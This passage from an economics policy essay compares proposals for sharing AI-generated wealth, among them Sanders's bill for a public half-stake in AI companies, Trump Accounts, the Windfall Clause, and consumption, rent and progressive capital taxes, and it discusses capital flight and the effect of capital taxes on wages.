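Sanders's bill would give the government half of each company it covers, through new shares issued to the Treasury. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that combines AI with other business would have to separate the two before issuing the shares. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares and name directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency,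 even where this conflicted with shareholders' financial interests.

The fund could spend 5 percent of its average value a year. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this spending would start at more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Altman's 5 percent would provide about $100 per person at the same valuations and payout rate.

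The cash is less certain. The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Since private owners would hold the other half of the shares, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Many AI companies pay no dividend. Fortune (2026) asked in July how the government would earn income from such stakes, and what would happen if share prices fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear the losses. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but citizens' payments would shrink if share prices fell.

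The bill would also make new investment more expensive, because a company that issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund and private owners each hold half of a company worth $1,000, and a new investor puts in $100 for shares worth $100. The company is now worth $1,100, of which the fund holds $550 and the new investor $100. The earlier private owners are left with $450, $50 less than before, so they would prefer to borrow, invest less, or found the next company abroad. The Center Square quotes critics who expect AI companies to move offshore.

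Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill in June, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. A congressional report warned in August that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, Congress would decide each year how to spend the money, and similar yearly decisions by legislators shrank Alaska's dividend.

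The Trump administration has shown interest in a public stake but has published no terms. Vice President JD Vance prefers having people own assets from the start ("pre-distribution") to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put AI shares into Trump Accounts.

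Trump Accounts are the only one of these ideas already in law. Under a 2025 act, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track American stocks, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 7 percent return, the government's $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. If the family adds the maximum each year, the account reaches about $173,000. The accounts give every eligible child some capital, but the largest gains go to children whose parents can already save, and adults who lose their jobs get nothing.

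*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, before anyone knows which companies will earn them. This needs no legislation. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of those between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $117 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion a year would owe about $176 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth.

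Companies might sign because a distant and unlikely obligation costs them little today. The difficulty is holding them to it. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before the cap had ever applied.

An objection in Prospect applies to all these plans. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so even Sanders's $350 billion would replace only about 3 percent of their pay. That is a good reason not to promise that an AI fund would provide a living income at today's values. If AI did take over most work, though, the companies doing it would probably earn far more than they do now, and the fund's income would grow with theirs, provided it owned the right companies.

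### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government should raise money as labor loses its role. Much of today's revenue comes from taxes on wages. If workers respond to the tax by working less, with ε measuring how strongly they respond, the most that a labor tax can raise is:

> maximum revenue ÷ output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages could raise at most 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and 5 percent when it is 5 percent. American governments collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. By this formula, no tax on wages could raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent.

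Korinek and Lockwood would then tax consumption first. Suppose someone has $1,000 and can earn 10 percent by waiting a year. If a consumption tax adds 50 percent to every price, the money buys $667 of goods today or $733 next year. Waiting still buys 10 percent more, so the tax gives no reason to save less. It works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend their wages or their wealth. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments, people who spend less than average receive more than they pay in tax.

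A 50 percent tax on capital income, in contrast, cuts a 10 percent annual return to 5 percent, and the loss compounds. Over 30 years, $1,000 grows to about $17,400 without the tax and $4,300 with it. Taxing robots or computing hardware also lowers the return on building them, so fewer are built and the economy produces less for everyone. A tax on machines inside firms also raises the cost of whatever they make. So Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's cleaning robot service or chatbot subscription at the point of sale, and exempt the robots and AI that businesses use in production.

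Consumption taxes also have limits. To raise 25 percent of GDP from consumption alone, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where people consume only 44 percent of output, the rate would be 57 percent. Higher rates encourage smuggling and unpaid work at home, and introducing them suddenly would burden retirees who had already paid income tax on their savings. Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile if the government can't raise consumption taxes far enough.

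Economic rents, the returns above what an investor needed to go ahead, are a better target for taxes. If a company would build a data center for a profit of 10 and earns 30, a tax of up to 20 still leaves it worth building. Land is the classic source of rent, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. Norway's 78 percent tax on oil comes close to their ideal because companies can also deduct their costs at that rate, so the state shares both gains and losses.

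Rents in AI are hard to recognize. Suppose ten laboratories each invest 10 and only one succeeds, earning 110. Its profit looks like pure rent, but the ten together made only 10 on the 100 they invested. If the government takes nearly all of the winner's profit and ignores the losers' losses, nobody will invest next time.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners with no further use for consumer goods, reinvest almost everything, so a consumption tax collects very little. They ask how much of the economy's growing capital people should consume each year. In their simplest model the answer is about 4 percent, the rate at which people discount the future. It is about 11 percent if people have a stronger preference for steady spending and capital grows by 20 percent a year.

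### Which machines earn the income?

A tax or a fund can also miss the income if it targets the wrong kind of capital. Growiec and colleagues separate AI software from the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots. Software is easy to copy, while each new robot takes materials and factory time to build. They therefore expect hardware to become the scarce input once AI can do all essential work, and its share of income to rise toward 100 percent while software's share falls toward zero. A token tax, which charges for each piece of text an AI model processes, might reduce inequality at first but would later raise almost nothing.

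By the same reasoning, a citizens' fund that held only shares in AI developers could miss most of the gains. Sanders's bill also includes data centers, chips and robotics, and OpenAI's proposal also includes firms that adopt AI. But the argument depends on competition among developers. If one company had a much better model and could keep it secret, its software would stay scarce.

Growiec and colleagues rank broad ownership of capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, above the other policies they compare. They also review a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which governments would cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building anything, which leaves less room for evasion.

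Growiec and colleagues rank policies differently from Korinek and Lockwood because they ask which policies reduce inequality most and leave out how savers respond to taxes. Korinek and Lockwood include that response, which is why they put consumption taxes first.

### The case for taxing capital itself

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments is more efficient, but they prefer a highly progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. A flat consumption tax can give everyone a good income while ownership of the machines keeps concentrating. They argue that if the aim is also to keep power spread out, the tax has to take a larger share of wealth as wealth grows. Otherwise, a society might as well put all capital under state ownership and share the income, which they see as the logical alternative to private ownership after full automation.

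They admit that taxing capital income would reduce output more than it does today. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on technology that makes labor more productive, so lower saving reduces the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. When machines build machines, saving determines the long-run growth rate too. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, and spending grows by 18 percent a year. If savers' preferences stayed the same, a 25 percent tax on that income would cut growth to about 13 percent a year, and after 20 years the economy would be 11.5 times its starting size rather than 27 times. People with no capital would still be much better off with the tax, since without it they would receive none of the extra output.

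To limit the effect on saving, Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances most heavily. People care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend, and around half of what they leave is savings they didn't live long enough to use. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than a yearly tax on the living. Trammell and Patel would use some of the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

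They don't think taxes on land and other natural resources would be enough. Landlords can't move land abroad, but a government can't collect more than the resource earns, and natural resources receive only about 5 percent of income.

### Capital flight

If only one country taxed capital heavily, it would risk losing that capital, since full automation would make it even easier for owners to invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine robot factories in remote regions, in international waters and eventually in space.

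Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people. A haven with enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so Trammell and Patel think an effective capital tax needs nearly every large country to take part. They expect designing a lasting global capital tax to be the world's most pressing problem one day, and they have only a tenuous hope that AI will make international tax agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

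Twelve rich countries had a yearly tax on net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Governments dropped these taxes partly because wealth moved abroad and partly because they had exempted so many assets that the taxes raised little. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. In 2025, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the tax's main rules.

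Governments can give companies less reason to move abroad. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues review would set a company's contribution to a citizens' fund according to its sales in the country, so that moving its data centers abroad wouldn't reduce what it owes. This works as long as the company still wants to sell in the country, and it has less reason to if people there have little income.

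### Would a capital tax lower wages?

A common objection to taxing capital is that workers end up paying the tax, because less investment leaves them with fewer tools. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a capital share of one third, 10 percent less capital lowers wages by about 3.5 percent. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) tested the objection in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, using thousands of changes in local business taxes in Germany, and found that workers bore about half the cost of a tax increase. A national tax might cost workers less, since a firm can leave a town more easily than a country, but the objection is serious while production still needs labor.

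The argument that taxing capital lowers wages weakens as machines replace workers. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the wage doesn't depend on how much capital there is, so taxing capital doesn't lower it. Even if it did, wages would be a small part of what people stood to gain or lose. If the 25 percent tax in the hundred-person economy reduced both the wage and capital income by a tenth, each person's wage would fall from 50 to 45, and each would receive a payment of about 214.
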